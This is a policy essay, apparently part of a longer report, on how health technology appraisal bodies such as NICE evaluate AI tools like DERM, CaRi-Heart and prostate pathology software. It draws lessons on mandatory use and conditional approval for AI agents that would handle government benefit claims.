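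The National HealthTech Access Programme makes this route a regular one for a small number of devices, diagnostics and digital tools (Digital Health, *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme*, February 2026). NICE announced two opening topics: a sponge on a string that collects cells from the gullet to detect cancer, and AI tools that read prostate and breast tissue. Ministers have also referred AI that analyses chest X-rays, subject to further evidence. On NICE's May 2026 list of AI guidance, the prostate and breast tools were the only topics in the appraisal programme. None of the AI guidance NICE had finished by then carried the funding duty.

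The prostate tools examine digitised slides of biopsy tissue, mark suspicious areas, grade any cancer and measure it. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), the final scope for the appraisal, rules out using them for final decisions without a pathologist's oversight. Laboratories may use them to sort slides by urgency, or as a first or second reader. NICE scheduled the committee meeting for 18 November 2026 and expects to publish guidance on 21 April 2027. NICE issued draft scope documents for the breast tools in March but gave no committee date.

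An appraisal body may decline to recommend a technology. In August 2024, Health Technology Wales found too little evidence to support routine use of AI on prostate biopsies (*Guidance published on AI assisted tools for prostate cancer diagnosis*, 2024). Newer studies may have changed that.

A funding duty would also not be enough by itself, because the tools work only on digitised slides. NICE's scope records that 25 of 27 pathology networks have begun digital reporting, but only about 51 trusts report more than half their cases that way. Some laboratories could therefore become entitled to funding for software they can use on only a minority of their work. Government offices would have the same problem with agents if their case records were on paper or in a system the agent couldn't access.

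The choice of route can also change the verdict. NICE applies its appraisal manual to technologies in the funded route, and the higher threshold that ministers set in 2026 applies only to appraisals. Software costing £32,000 per QALY might therefore pass as an appraisal topic but fail as an ordinary HealthTech topic. An appraisal body for agents should use one standard of value and decide separately how binding each verdict will be.

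### What the CaRi-Heart recommendation does and does not require

On 2 December 2026 NICE recommended CaRi-Heart, software that detects inflammation around the heart's arteries on a routine CT scan. It combines the result with other risk factors to estimate a person's chance of dying from heart disease. In 2023 NICE had confined it to research, because nobody knew how far it would change doctors' decisions, what it would cost the NHS, or whether patients would do better. NICE reconsidered that verdict in its *Review decision* (2025). It then scheduled two committee meetings with a public consultation between them.

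In *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*, Oxford's NIHR Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the research behind the product, reports a recommendation that lets doctors give the test to everyone who has the scan after chest pain. But *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NICE recommended routine use only for people whose scans show no obstructive disease. For people whose scans do show it, NICE recommended three years' use while researchers collect evidence. *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (NICE, 2026) cites a large UK group in which about 81 per cent of people scanned had no obstructive disease. If the same share applied to the roughly 300,000 scans done in England each year, the routine recommendation would cover about 243,000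 and the temporary one 57,000.

Neither part triggers the automatic funding duty, because CaRi-Heart went through the HealthTech programme. A hospital trust has to consider the guidance, but it may spend the money on extra nurses instead. A cardiologist may judge that the score would add nothing for a particular patient, and a patient with a high score may decline the statin. Faisal found no published timetable for individual trusts, and only five trusts were piloting the software when NICE wrote its scope in March. The recommendation does make refusal harder to defend, because a trust can no longer reject CaRi-Heart on the grounds that NICE considers it unproven.

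The software may prevent cardiac deaths, but nobody has yet observed that effect. In the pilot, about half of more than 1,600 patients started a statin or moved to a higher dose after doctors saw the results. This change in treatment is only a proxy for the heart attacks it may prevent. The prediction that the software could prevent 12 per cent of cardiac deaths comes from modelling by the team that developed it. Faisal reports the same result as 129 fewer deaths for every 5,000 patients. If 129 deaths are 12 per cent of the total, about 1,075 of the 5,000 would otherwise die of heart disease, so the model presumably follows patients for decades.

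### A duty to provide and a duty to use

A drug that the NHS must fund still reaches a patient only if a doctor offers it and the patient accepts. AI can weaken both safeguards. A man may never find out that a laboratory used AI to read his biopsy. CaRi-Heart calculates a risk score from a scan that the patient has already had, so the score is harder to refuse than a statin. Experts told NICE that some people might worry about how a recorded score could affect their employment or insurance.

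The department could require processing centres to offer the benefits agent, require officers to use it, or require claimants to let it handle their claims. The first duty resembles the NHS funding duty. The other two need more evidence, because they remove choices that might protect people from a bad result.

Suppose $\Delta$ is the change in correct decisions per 100 claims when a particular officer uses the agent. If officers may choose, and each knows whether the agent helps, the average gain is

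$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta, 0)]$$

If the department requires everyone to use it, the average gain is only

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$$

Suppose an AI agent helps 60 per cent of officers get four more decisions right per 100 claims but causes the other 40 per cent to get three more wrong. Requiring every officer to use it would add an average of 1.2 correct decisions per 100 claims. Letting officers choose would add 2.4 if only those it helps used it. A trial that reported only the average would make requiring use look worthwhile, although it would achieve half as much as letting officers choose.

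This argument depends on officers knowing what helps them, and often they don't. The software developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Officers may also put their own convenience ahead of an accurate decision for the claimant. Requiring them to use the agent is therefore easier to justify if the trial included officers who didn't want it and their decisions improved too. A requirement may also be justified if running two procedures side by side costs more than letting officers choose is worth. A sensible requirement would still let an officer decide a particular case without the agent and record why.

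Claimants have the least choice, since they can't take their claim to another department. When a significant decision about someone is made without meaningful human involvement, UK data protection law lets them learn about the decision, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The benefits agent would normally fall outside these rules because an officer decides every claim, but an officer who approved each draft in ten seconds would provide little of the protection that human involvement is meant to provide. The department could offer any claimant a decision made without the agent. It would be useful to know if thousands accepted, though they might be responding to alarming rumours.

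### Governments that have already required AI

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them all to learn it and make it part of their work. This was a strong direction because it came from the top of a military hierarchy, although it prescribed no particular task. The Air Force had been running an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, since mid-2024, so the department had reason to think staff would use such a tool. There seems to be no published trial from before the launch comparing work done with and without the models.

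Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, went further in January 2026 with a scheme called WISeR. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, are necessary before Medicare pays for them. Doctors may skip requesting approval in advance, but a reviewer then examines the claim before payment. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to find treatments unnecessary.

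Medicare had some evidence for reviewing treatments in advance, because an earlier trial without AI had sharply cut its spending on routine ambulance journeys. It also knew that reviewers could wrongly refuse requests. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined a sample of advance requests that private Medicare plans had refused, and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. None of this evidence came from testing the companies' AI. WISeR is officially an experiment that Medicare must evaluate, but patients in the six states take part whether they want to or not.

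Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest precedent for a required benefits agent, although it used simple automation rather than modern AI. From 2015 the government compared people's benefit payments with their annual tax records. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year and demanded repayment when the average didn't match what the person had reported. People whose earnings varied received false debts and had to disprove them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method lacked a legal basis. The government pursued more than 400,000 people before ending the scheme in 2020, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023.

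An appraisal could have stopped Robodebt without a randomised trial. A precise specification would have exposed the income averaging, and a subgroup analysis would have shown its effect on casual workers. For GenAI.mil, an appraisal might well have ended in a recommendation to permit wide use of the models but not require it anywhere until someone had measured the results.

### What makes a verdict legitimate

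Evidence can't settle whether faster payments are worth a few more mistakes, because reasonable people weigh the two differently. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, tackled the same problem in health care in the late 1990s. People don't agree on principles precise enough to decide who should get a scarce treatment, so Daniels and Sabin asked what would make a decision acceptable even to those who lost by it. Their answer, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

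- The body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant.
- People can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it.
- Somebody makes sure that the body meets the other conditions.

NICE does much of this. Its committee members are independent and declare their interests, and a member with a serious conflict takes no part in the decision. NICE also consulted interested organisations before it settled the scope for the prostate tools, and published its replies in the 76-page *Response to stakeholder organisation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026). Consulting on the scope takes a lot of work, but it lets organisations object to a weak comparator before the committee chooses it, because objections to the final answer come too late.

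Organisations that took part in a technology appraisal can appeal if they think NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. The appeal panel can send the matter back to the committee but can't write a new recommendation. HealthTech guidance has a narrower stage called resolution, which covers only factual errors and breaches of procedure. NICE scheduled it for CaRi-Heart on 5 November. The DERM guidance is also HealthTech guidance, so somebody who thought NICE had misjudged how safely DERM can work without a clinician couldn't bring the kind of appeal open to a drug company. Autonomous systems seem to need the broader appeal more than drugs do, because the judgement is harder and the critics are more likely to be patients or professionals than a rival firm.

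The courts can enforce fairness too. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by giving Eisai, the maker of an Alzheimer's drug, a read-only copy of its economic model. Eisai could see the calculations but couldn't rerun them with other assumptions. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a chance to run the agent. A charity that suspects the benefits agent of mishandling claims from the self-employed would need to submit invented claims and check the resulting awards. Because this might expose the developer's trade secrets, the appraisal body could host the tests and release only the results.

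Claimants would also need to be able to appeal against decisions in their own cases. One kind of appeal can't replace the other, because a thousand families might each win their case without anybody reconsidering whether the department should be using the agent.

Accountability for reasonableness has limits. A body could publish every reason and hear every objection, yet still give ministers the answer they wanted. A developer can also afford economists and lawyers for every consultation, while most housing claimants can't. The appraisal body could reduce that imbalance by paying claimants' organisations to take part and giving them their own analyst.

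### Pressures on the appraisal body

An appraisal body depends on developers for much of its information about a product. NICE's scope for CaRi-Heart described the product partly from the company's information, which NICE noted it had not independently evaluated. This is normal at the scoping stage, and academic reviewers examine the company's evidence later. Unlike with a drug, the body can test some claims about an agent directly by running the agent on cases the body has chosen.

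Finding people to run those tests may be harder. Hill and colleagues argue that frontier AI raises clinical, technical, organisational and behavioural questions together, and that NICE's decisions could become inconsistent and slow without steady access to experts in all four areas. Many people who understand the most advanced models work, or have worked, for the companies that make them. If the body excluded everyone with a past connection to a developer, it might lose most of its technical expertise. It could instead let them give evidence and answer questions, as NICE does with clinical specialists, but keep them off the committee that decides.

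Political pressure can arrive before the appraisal starts. NHS England began consulting suppliers on its commercial strategy in November 2025 (*AI in Histopathology to Support Prostate & Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, 2025), more than five months before NICE settled its scope for the prostate tools. This planning is sensible because the NHS needs to be ready if NICE says yes, but it also makes a refusal more awkward. NICE may have been right to campaign for the wider programme, but having done so, it will want the programme to succeed. When the government announced in July 2025 that NICE's medicines programme would be extended to devices and digital products, NICE said it had long advocated the change.

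The number of suppliers matters because a refusal often starts a negotiation. NICE can turn down a drug at one price, and the company may return with a discount to avoid losing the whole NHS market. A single benefits department has much less bargaining power over the few companies that make leading AI models. Once its officers have organised their work around one company's agent, that company may not believe a threat to withdraw approval. Governments could gain bargaining power by appraising and buying agents together, but a mistake in the shared appraisal would then affect all of them.

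Speed is the hardest of these pressures to relieve without giving something up. NICE listed the prostate tools for development in October 2025 and expects to publish in April 2027, about 18 months later. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, about one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizons of general agents would double five times in that period. Cutting consultation would probably save little time, though it is the obvious stage to cut because it produces no new trial data. For CaRi-Heart, NICE allowed three weeks for comments on its draft, out of the nine months between final scope and publication. It would be better to save time on preparatory work, by reusing test cases and keeping a file on each developer, than on the stages that let people object.

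### Which changes NICE could make first

Hill and colleagues ranked their twelve recommendations partly by how much each would change NICE's current practice. NICE could adopt the easiest ones, such as requiring a justified comparator, largely by updating its guidance and templates. Tying guidance to a specific version of a system would need piloting, because NICE and the suppliers would have to agree on what counts as the same system, and NICE's staff would have to be able to keep up with the reassessments.

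The longest-term changes proposed, such as structured specifications, may need new kinds of evidence and closer links with developers and hospitals. They may also need supervision after the decision, and not all of that would be NICE's job.

The order might be different for AI agents in government. NICE advises hospitals that mostly sign their own contracts, so it has limited power to make a supplier describe its system or announce an update. A department that buys an agent can make payment conditional on both, and an appraisal body working with government buyers could insist on a full specification from the start. Expertise would still take years to build. Until then, the body could appraise only the few agents whose use someone proposes to make mandatory, because that is where people have the least power to protect themselves from a bad decision.

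## Conditional approval while evidence is gathered

A committee may find a technology promising without being able to tell whether it is good enough to recommend. Refusing it may leave people without something useful for years, but approving it removes much of the developer's reason to finish the research. With conditional approval, the committee postpones its verdict and lets people use the technology, or lets a health service fund it, for a limited time while researchers collect specified evidence. Medicare calls this coverage with evidence development, and NICE calls it managed access when the technology is a drug.

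An agreement of this kind needs six parts. For the benefits agent, they might look like this.

| Part | What it settles | Possible terms for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Named uncertainties | Which open questions prevent a verdict now | Do wrongful refusals rise? Do the self-employed fare worse? |
| Study plan | Who will answer them, and with what comparison | A lottery sends one claim in five to officers without the agent; outside auditors recheck a sample from both groups |
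| Time limit | When permission ends | Twelve months from the first live claim |
| Safeguards | How to protect people in the meantime | An officer decides every claim; a second officer checks every refusal |
| Price | Who pays for the uncertainty | A monthly fee with no minimum term; the developer pays for the audit |
| Exit | What happens if the evidence is bad or missing | Use stops unless the committee renews it; the centres keep enough trained officers to take over within a month |

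If conditional approval continues until somebody withdraws it, a developer with doubtful results can keep selling its agent while its study runs late. A fixed end date gives the developer a strong reason to finish the study. The price also affects how risk is shared. A department that pays the full price during the trial year bears the whole risk that the agent is useless, whereas a lower fee or a refund would make the developer share it.

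### How DERM discharges patients

The nearest example to an autonomous agent is DERM, skin-cancer software made by the London company Skin Analytics. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60 per cent are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6 per cent of those patients have it. The other 94 per cent take up appointments that people with painful conditions such as psoriasis are waiting for.

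DERM is meant to remove some of the 94 per cent from the queue. A member of staff photographs the mole or patch with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The software puts the mole or patch into one of seven categories, choosing the more serious one if there are features of two. If the result is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a clinician looking at the picture, and receives advice on what changes to watch for. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

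In May 2025 NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while researchers collect more evidence. Its committee had wanted to confine DERM to research, but a resolution panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for such decisions. An assessment costs £30 per referral, plus £8.20 if NHS staff review the case. Skin Analytics reduces the combined price by £2.30, to £35.90, if the hospital sends it the biopsy results, which could help to show whether the product works.

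### What NICE knew when it said yes

The worst mistake DERM can make is to send home someone with cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, was 94.0 per cent in one study, compared with 97.0 per cent for dermatologists looking at photographs. The published confidence intervals imply that the study included about 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the dermatologists two. In another study, DERM's sensitivity was 96.0 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for dermatologists who saw patients in person.

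Neither study tested whether the two methods were equivalent. The committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. That is correct, but a study with 67 cancers would probably not detect a difference even if DERM missed twice as many. The company also had data from 85,955 lesions in NHS services, which gave a sensitivity of 97 per cent. Only 27,747 of those lesions had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a known final outcome.

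DERM's value for money depends more on its specificity, the share of people without cancer whom it clears. The company's economic model put this at 42 per cent. Estimates for teledermatology ranged from 35 per cent, in data from DERM's own pilots, to 84.3 per cent, in a systematic review. Suppose 1,000 people have urgent referrals, 940 of them don't have cancer, and all are eligible for both methods.

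| Method | Assumed specificity | People without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Teledermatology, lowest estimate | 35% | 329 |
| DERM | 42% | 395 |
| Teledermatology, highest estimate | 84.3% | 792 |

The NHS would pay £30,000 to clear 66 more people under the lowest estimate, or about 400 fewer under the highest. DERM's specificity is also uncertain, since researchers measured it at above 70 per cent at two trusts. NICE could not say whether DERM was good value compared with a well-run teledermatology service, because nobody knew how good those services were.

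*Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, an early study by NIHR ARC KSS, met the same difficulty. Staff at the pilot sites said the new services had transformed their capacity, but it was unclear whether the software was responsible or whether photographs and remote review would have done as much without it.

There were two further gaps. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for DERM, for instance because hair obscured them or they were on the palms or soles. Some of the people DERM clears also still need treatment for a rash or another benign condition, so they may only move from the urgent queue to the non-urgent one. Clinicians asked whether that would free any appointments.

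### The conditions and what became of them

As a condition of approval, NICE requires a clinician as well as DERM to review lesions on black or brown skin, because the two main studies included almost nobody with black skin (none in one, 1 per cent in the other). Hospitals must also monitor DERM's accuracy. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent, and that a hospital new to DERM should consider having a clinician check its results until staff are confident enough to let it work alone.

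NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) makes the company responsible for ensuring the evidence is collected. NICE checks after six months that agreements are in place, then checks each year that the work is on course. The company must report new safety concerns and any significant change to the software. NICE can extend the evidence-gathering period, and it can withdraw the guidance if the study is late or unlikely to answer the questions.

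The plan suggests two non-randomised study designs. One compares hospitals that use DERM with similar hospitals that use teledermatology alone, and the other compares a hospital before and after it adopts DERM. The second has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparison in Colorado, though NICE asks hospitals to let staff get used to the software before collecting the later data.

In March 2026 NICE downgraded the question of how DERM's accuracy compares with that of teledermatology. The original plan listed this evidence as essential, meaning that the committee could not recommend DERM without it. The revised plan lists it as evidence that would only support a decision, although another part of the plan still describes diagnostic accuracy as essential. NICE gave no reason in the note recording the change, though it now rates the existing evidence as good but indirect. NICE may well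 be right that DERM's effect on workload is the larger unknown, but naming uncertainties in advance loses much of its benefit if the appraisal body can relax the requirement to resolve one of them halfway through. An appraisal body for agents should therefore consult before making such a change and publish its reasons.

A study large enough to answer the questions now exists on paper. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a comparison of up to 16 NHS trusts, about half of them with DERM, using the records of at least 200,000 adults. It will compare four arrangements:

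- DERM discharging low-risk patients by itself
- DERM deciding whether to discharge patients or pass them to remote reviewers
- remote reviewers without DERM
- direct referral to a specialist

University and NHS researchers will analyse the results, and Skin Analytics will have no say in how they interpret them. But the study was still in set-up when the team approved its public documents in June 2026, 13 months into a 36-month period.

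If 6 per cent of the 200,000 people have cancer, REAL-DERM will include about 12,000 cancers and could easily detect a three-point difference in sensitivity. NICE will probably learn much less from it about darker skin. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, which suggests the study will include fewer than 60 cancers in these groups, with fewer than 30 among patients DERM assessed. Even if DERM missed none of those, its true miss rate could be around 10 per cent. The researchers would need to gather cases from many more hospitals or from other countries, which may take more than three years.

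The study also shows how the cost of evidence can shift from the company to the public. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that the company alone has the duty to generate evidence, but NHS England commissioned REAL-DERM and the government's Office for Life Sciences is paying for it. The public money may be well spent, because it makes the study more independent, but it should be counted as part of the price of DERM.

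A hospital in north-west England has published its own results for the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there from November 2024 (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). Among lesions that were biopsied, DERM detected 95.3 per cent of cancers, and dermatologists named cancer as their first diagnosis for 88.5 per cent of them. This comparison favours the software, because the dermatologists were suspicious enough to order a biopsy even when they listed another diagnosis first.

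The hospital required a human check before DERM could discharge anyone. Reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which the software had suggested a diagnosis, and referred 80 of the patients to a dermatologist. Four of the lesions that DERM had called benign were cancers: three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Their study shows that a second reader catches some of DERM's mistakes, and NICE's assessors had similarly estimated that human review could raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 per cent. The study can't show that DERM alone would do worse than a dermatologist alone, since dermatologists also clear some cancers by mistake.

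### Several products on one approval

NICE has since used conditional approval for groups of AI products. *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening* (pharmaphorum) reports a four-year approval for software that points out growths during a colonoscopy. On 23 October 2026, NICE published draft guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on MRI scans of the prostate. These products are separate from the biopsy tools in NICE's technology appraisal programme.

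The draft would let the NHS use and pay for five of the prostate products for two years, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*. NICE wants more research on two others first. The five companies would have to show how accurate their products are in ordinary hospitals and how the products affect biopsy numbers, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' health.

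The last of these is the hardest to show in two years. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never cause symptoms, so a tool that finds more of them may lead to more treatment without helping anyone. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology, makes this point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan* and asks whether the tools find the cancers that matter and spare men unnecessary biopsies. A two-year study can count biopsies but is unlikely to show whether men live longer.

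The risk is also lower than with DERM because a radiologist still reads every scan. This makes conditional approval easier to defend on limited evidence, but the benefit is harder to detect because the radiologist would have found most of the cancers anyway.

If five products approved as a group collect the same outcomes over the same two years, a committee can compare them with each other at the end, provided that hospitals don't all choose the same one. Approving agents as a group would have the same advantage. A government could conditionally approve three benefits agents on common terms and assign them to offices by lottery, which would avoid the weak indirect comparisons that HTA bodies often have to make between drugs.

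### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is piloting an AI system that is closer to an agent, though no HTA body is involved. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to relax its rules for the company during the pilot, and the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out the conditions. The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

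The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later phases are meant to hand more of the work to the AI. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in the first phase. The state had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

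Published accounts give different figures for how often doctors agree with the system. They also differ on whether doctors must review 250 renewals in total or 250 for each class of drug before the next phase. The state's status update and its later memorandum give neither figure. The pilot covers about 190 medicines, so if 250 reviews were enough for the whole list, each medicine would get fewer than two on average, and doctors might never see the system handle some of the riskier ones.

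In the status update, Doctronic rated each case where its doctors and its AI disagreed, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It would be better if someone else rated them. Agreement is also a doubtful measure when the doctor sees the AI's proposal first, because the doctor may follow it even when it's wrong, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did with a chatbot's suggestions. The state could test for this by having some doctors decide on renewals without seeing the AI's proposal.

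Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs on the list. They were worried about medicines for irregular heartbeats, about bleeding in patients who take blood thinners, and about steroids and diuretics when the AI can't see a patient's full record. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded in May with a memorandum that proposed tighter conditions:

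- remove flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs from the list
- ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and send any worrying answer to a doctor
- require these patients to see a doctor after about 90 days
- delete the company's claim that nobody can hold it liable for malpractice, and lift its cap on damages for renewals

Clinical experts had already removed several drugs before the launch, so the problems that the boards' members found were ones the first review had left in. This is a good argument for publishing an agent's list of permitted tasks and inviting critics to examine it.

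The office did not accept the critics' wider demand that the AI renew a prescription only if it can see the patient's medical record or the patient has first spoken to a clinician. It proposed that Doctronic encourage both but let patients decline. Its comparator was existing practice, in which pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill using only dispensing records, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of them. The office was right to compare the AI with real practice, but it conceded that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist can talk to the patient, and missing test results matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot is for.

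The pilot's weakest point is its evidence on benefit. Patients and pharmacists had told the office that the service was convenient, but the office had no robust data because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, after it knew more about safety. Putting safety first makes sense when deciding how much the AI may do alone, but there is no reason to delay measuring benefit. To find out whether patients miss fewer doses, researchers need to know how many they missed before, and to follow similar patients who don't use the service. The office acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't. If the benefits department postponed its measurements in this way, after a year it would know that its agent had done no obvious harm, but not whether to keep it.

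### How often the evidence arrived

Health systems have made bargains like these for about 30 years. The early ones worked badly when nobody had to act on the result.

One of the most useful conditional approvals came from Medicare. In the mid-1990s surgeons were removing damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema, without good evidence that this helped. Medicare stopped paying for the operation except within a randomised trial. The trial enrolled 1,218 patients, and its 2003 results showed that the operation did not extend life on average. It helped people with damage mainly in the upper lungs and a low capacity for exercise, and it killed some of the frailest patients. Medicare then covered the operation only for the kinds of patient who seemed to benefit.

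Medicare's later record is poorer. Since 2005 it has attached evidence conditions to roughly two dozen technologies, and by 2022 it had ended the conditions for fewer than half of them. From 2005 until 2018, hospitals had to send data on many patients with implanted defibrillators. Medicare has rarely withdrawn coverage, but its national coverage for a type of bone scan lapsed at the end of 2017. A registry had shown that the scans changed doctors' plans, but Medicare was not satisfied that patients did any better.

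England's scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs shows how a weak comparator can undermine a long study. In 2002 NICE declined to recommend beta interferon and glatiramer acetate. The NHS agreed to pay for them and follow about 5,000 patients, with price cuts if the drugs turned out to cost more than £36,000 per QALY. In the first results, published in 2009, patients on the drugs seemed to be getting worse faster than untreated patients from an older Canadian study. The scheme's advisers thought it was too early to cut the prices. Later analyses used a different group of untreated Canadian patients and found that the drugs did slow the disease. NICE reviewed the drugs in 2018, 16 years after its first decision, and recommended most of them. By then, newer drugs had overtaken them.

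Between 2010 and 2016, the Cancer Drugs Fund spent about £1.3 billion on drugs that the NHS did not otherwise fund, without collecting the data needed to show whether patients benefited. NICE and NHS England relaunched it in 2016 with an evidence plan and an end date for each drug. Most of the drugs that have reached their end date have moved to routine funding.

Olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcomas, a rare group of cancers, entered the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2017. In a trial of 133 patients, it had appeared to extend median survival by almost a year. In a trial of 509 patients, reported in 2019, it made practically no difference, and the company took it off the market. This is how conditional approval should work, but the larger trial was already under way when the drug entered the fund, so the fund did not have to persuade anybody to start one.

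Germany sets the firmest deadline for gathering evidence. Since 2020 its health insurers have had to pay for listed health apps when a doctor prescribes them. An app can join the list provisionally for a year, with a possible second year, while its maker runs a comparative study. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed nearly 70 apps, most of them provisionally at first, and had removed about ten, including a migraine app whose study did not show the expected benefit. The scheme's weakness is that makers set their own prices for the first year, often several hundred euros for 90 days, so insurers pay the highest prices while evidence of benefit is still limited.

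| Scheme | Did the evidence arrive? | Was anything withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, from 2005 | For fewer than half of about two dozen technologies by 2022 | Rarely |
| Multiple sclerosis drugs, 2002 | Yes, but a verdict took 16 years | One brand, in 2018 |
| Cancer Drugs Fund, 2010 to 2016 | Almost none | Some drugs, mainly to control spending |
| Cancer Drugs Fund, from 2016 | Usually | A minority, including olaratumab |
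| German health apps, from 2020 | Usually, often after an extension | About ten of nearly 70 |

The two schemes where evidence usually arrived both give each product an end date and a review that it can fail. They also differ from the other schemes in many other ways, so the deadline may not be the only reason the evidence arrived. High pass rates could mean either that the bodies chose promising products or that a product is hard to remove once thousands of people rely on it.

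### When to use an agent before the evidence is in

Whether conditional use is better than waiting depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose a department is deciding whether to use an agent for the next five years. There is a 60 per cent chance that the agent is good and yields £10 million a year, and a 40 per cent chance that it is bad and loses £8 million a year. The expected value of one year's use is £2.8 million. The department will know which after a year, whether it uses the agent in the meantime or only studies it.

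The department can adopt the agent permanently, study it first and adopt it only if it is good, or use it for a year and stop if it is bad. If $K$ is the cost of reversal in millions of pounds, the expected values are

$$\text{Permanent adoption} = 5 \times 2.8 = 14$$

$$\text{Research first} = 4 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 24$$

$$\text{Conditional use} = 2.8 + 24 - 0.4K = 26.8 - 0.4K$$

Permanent adoption has a positive expected value and would pass an ordinary net-benefit test, yet it is £10 million worse than waiting a year. The difference comes from being able to avoid four bad years. Conditional use adds the first year's £2.8 million but carries a 40 per cent chance of having to pay for reversal. It beats research first only if

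$$K < \frac{2.8}{0.4} = 7$$

If reversal costs £3 million, conditional use is worth £25.6 million and is the best choice. If reversal costs £10 million, that value falls to £22.8 million and the department should do the research first. An agent whose first year has a negative expected value should never get conditional approval on these grounds, however cheap it is to remove.

The calculation also assumes that the evidence arrives and that the department acts on it, which the record of past schemes makes doubtful. Let $q$ be the chance of this, and suppose that otherwise the agent simply stays in use for all five years. Conditional use is then worth

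$$14 + q(12.8 - 0.4K)$$

Even if reversal costs nothing, $q$ has to be above 78 per cent for conditional use to be better than doing the research first. With a reversal cost of £3 million, it has to be above 86 per cent. Medicare's scheme would have fallen well short of both thresholds. Research done first can also fail, and if it were as likely to fail as research done during conditional use, conditional use would be the better option in this example. But a developer that can't sell its agent until the research is done has a stronger reason to finish it.

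Protecting the evidence costs little. Suppose reversal costs £3 million and the department keeps a fifth of its work free of the agent during the first year for comparison. If benefits and reversal costs both shrink by a fifth, the expected value falls by £0.32 million. That loss is worth accepting to keep $q$ high, especially since METR found that people used to AI may refuse to work without it.

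### What reversal costs

When the NHS stops funding a drug after a period of managed access, patients already taking it can usually continue, and doctors go back to prescribing the older treatment for new patients. An agent may be harder to remove. By the end of the year, the department may have let experienced officers go, closed the old case system and signed a contract with a minimum fee. To withdraw the agent, it would have to recruit and train people while claims piled up, and recheck decisions the agent had influenced.

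The department can reduce most of these costs before it starts. It can keep the old system running, leave vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing people, and give every officer some claims to decide without the agent. It can also insist on a contract that ends when the approval does. These precautions cost money and reduce the first year's savings, which may be why enthusiastic buyers skip them. In the example, reducing the cost of reversal from £20 million to £5 million is worth up to £0.8 million, because conditional use would then beat doing the research first by that amount. It would be worth up to £6 million if doing the research first were not an option.

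DERM shows how quickly a conditional technology can become hard to remove. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 trusts in the region are adopting it for three years from autumn 2026. The region has 9 million people, and 25 trusts elsewhere already use the software. The rollout will run until about autumn 2029, but NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028. NICE had advised hospitals to consider its later review when agreeing contract lengths. If NICE then rejects DERM, the South East's hospitals could still be paying for it more than a year later, unless the region's contract has a break clause.

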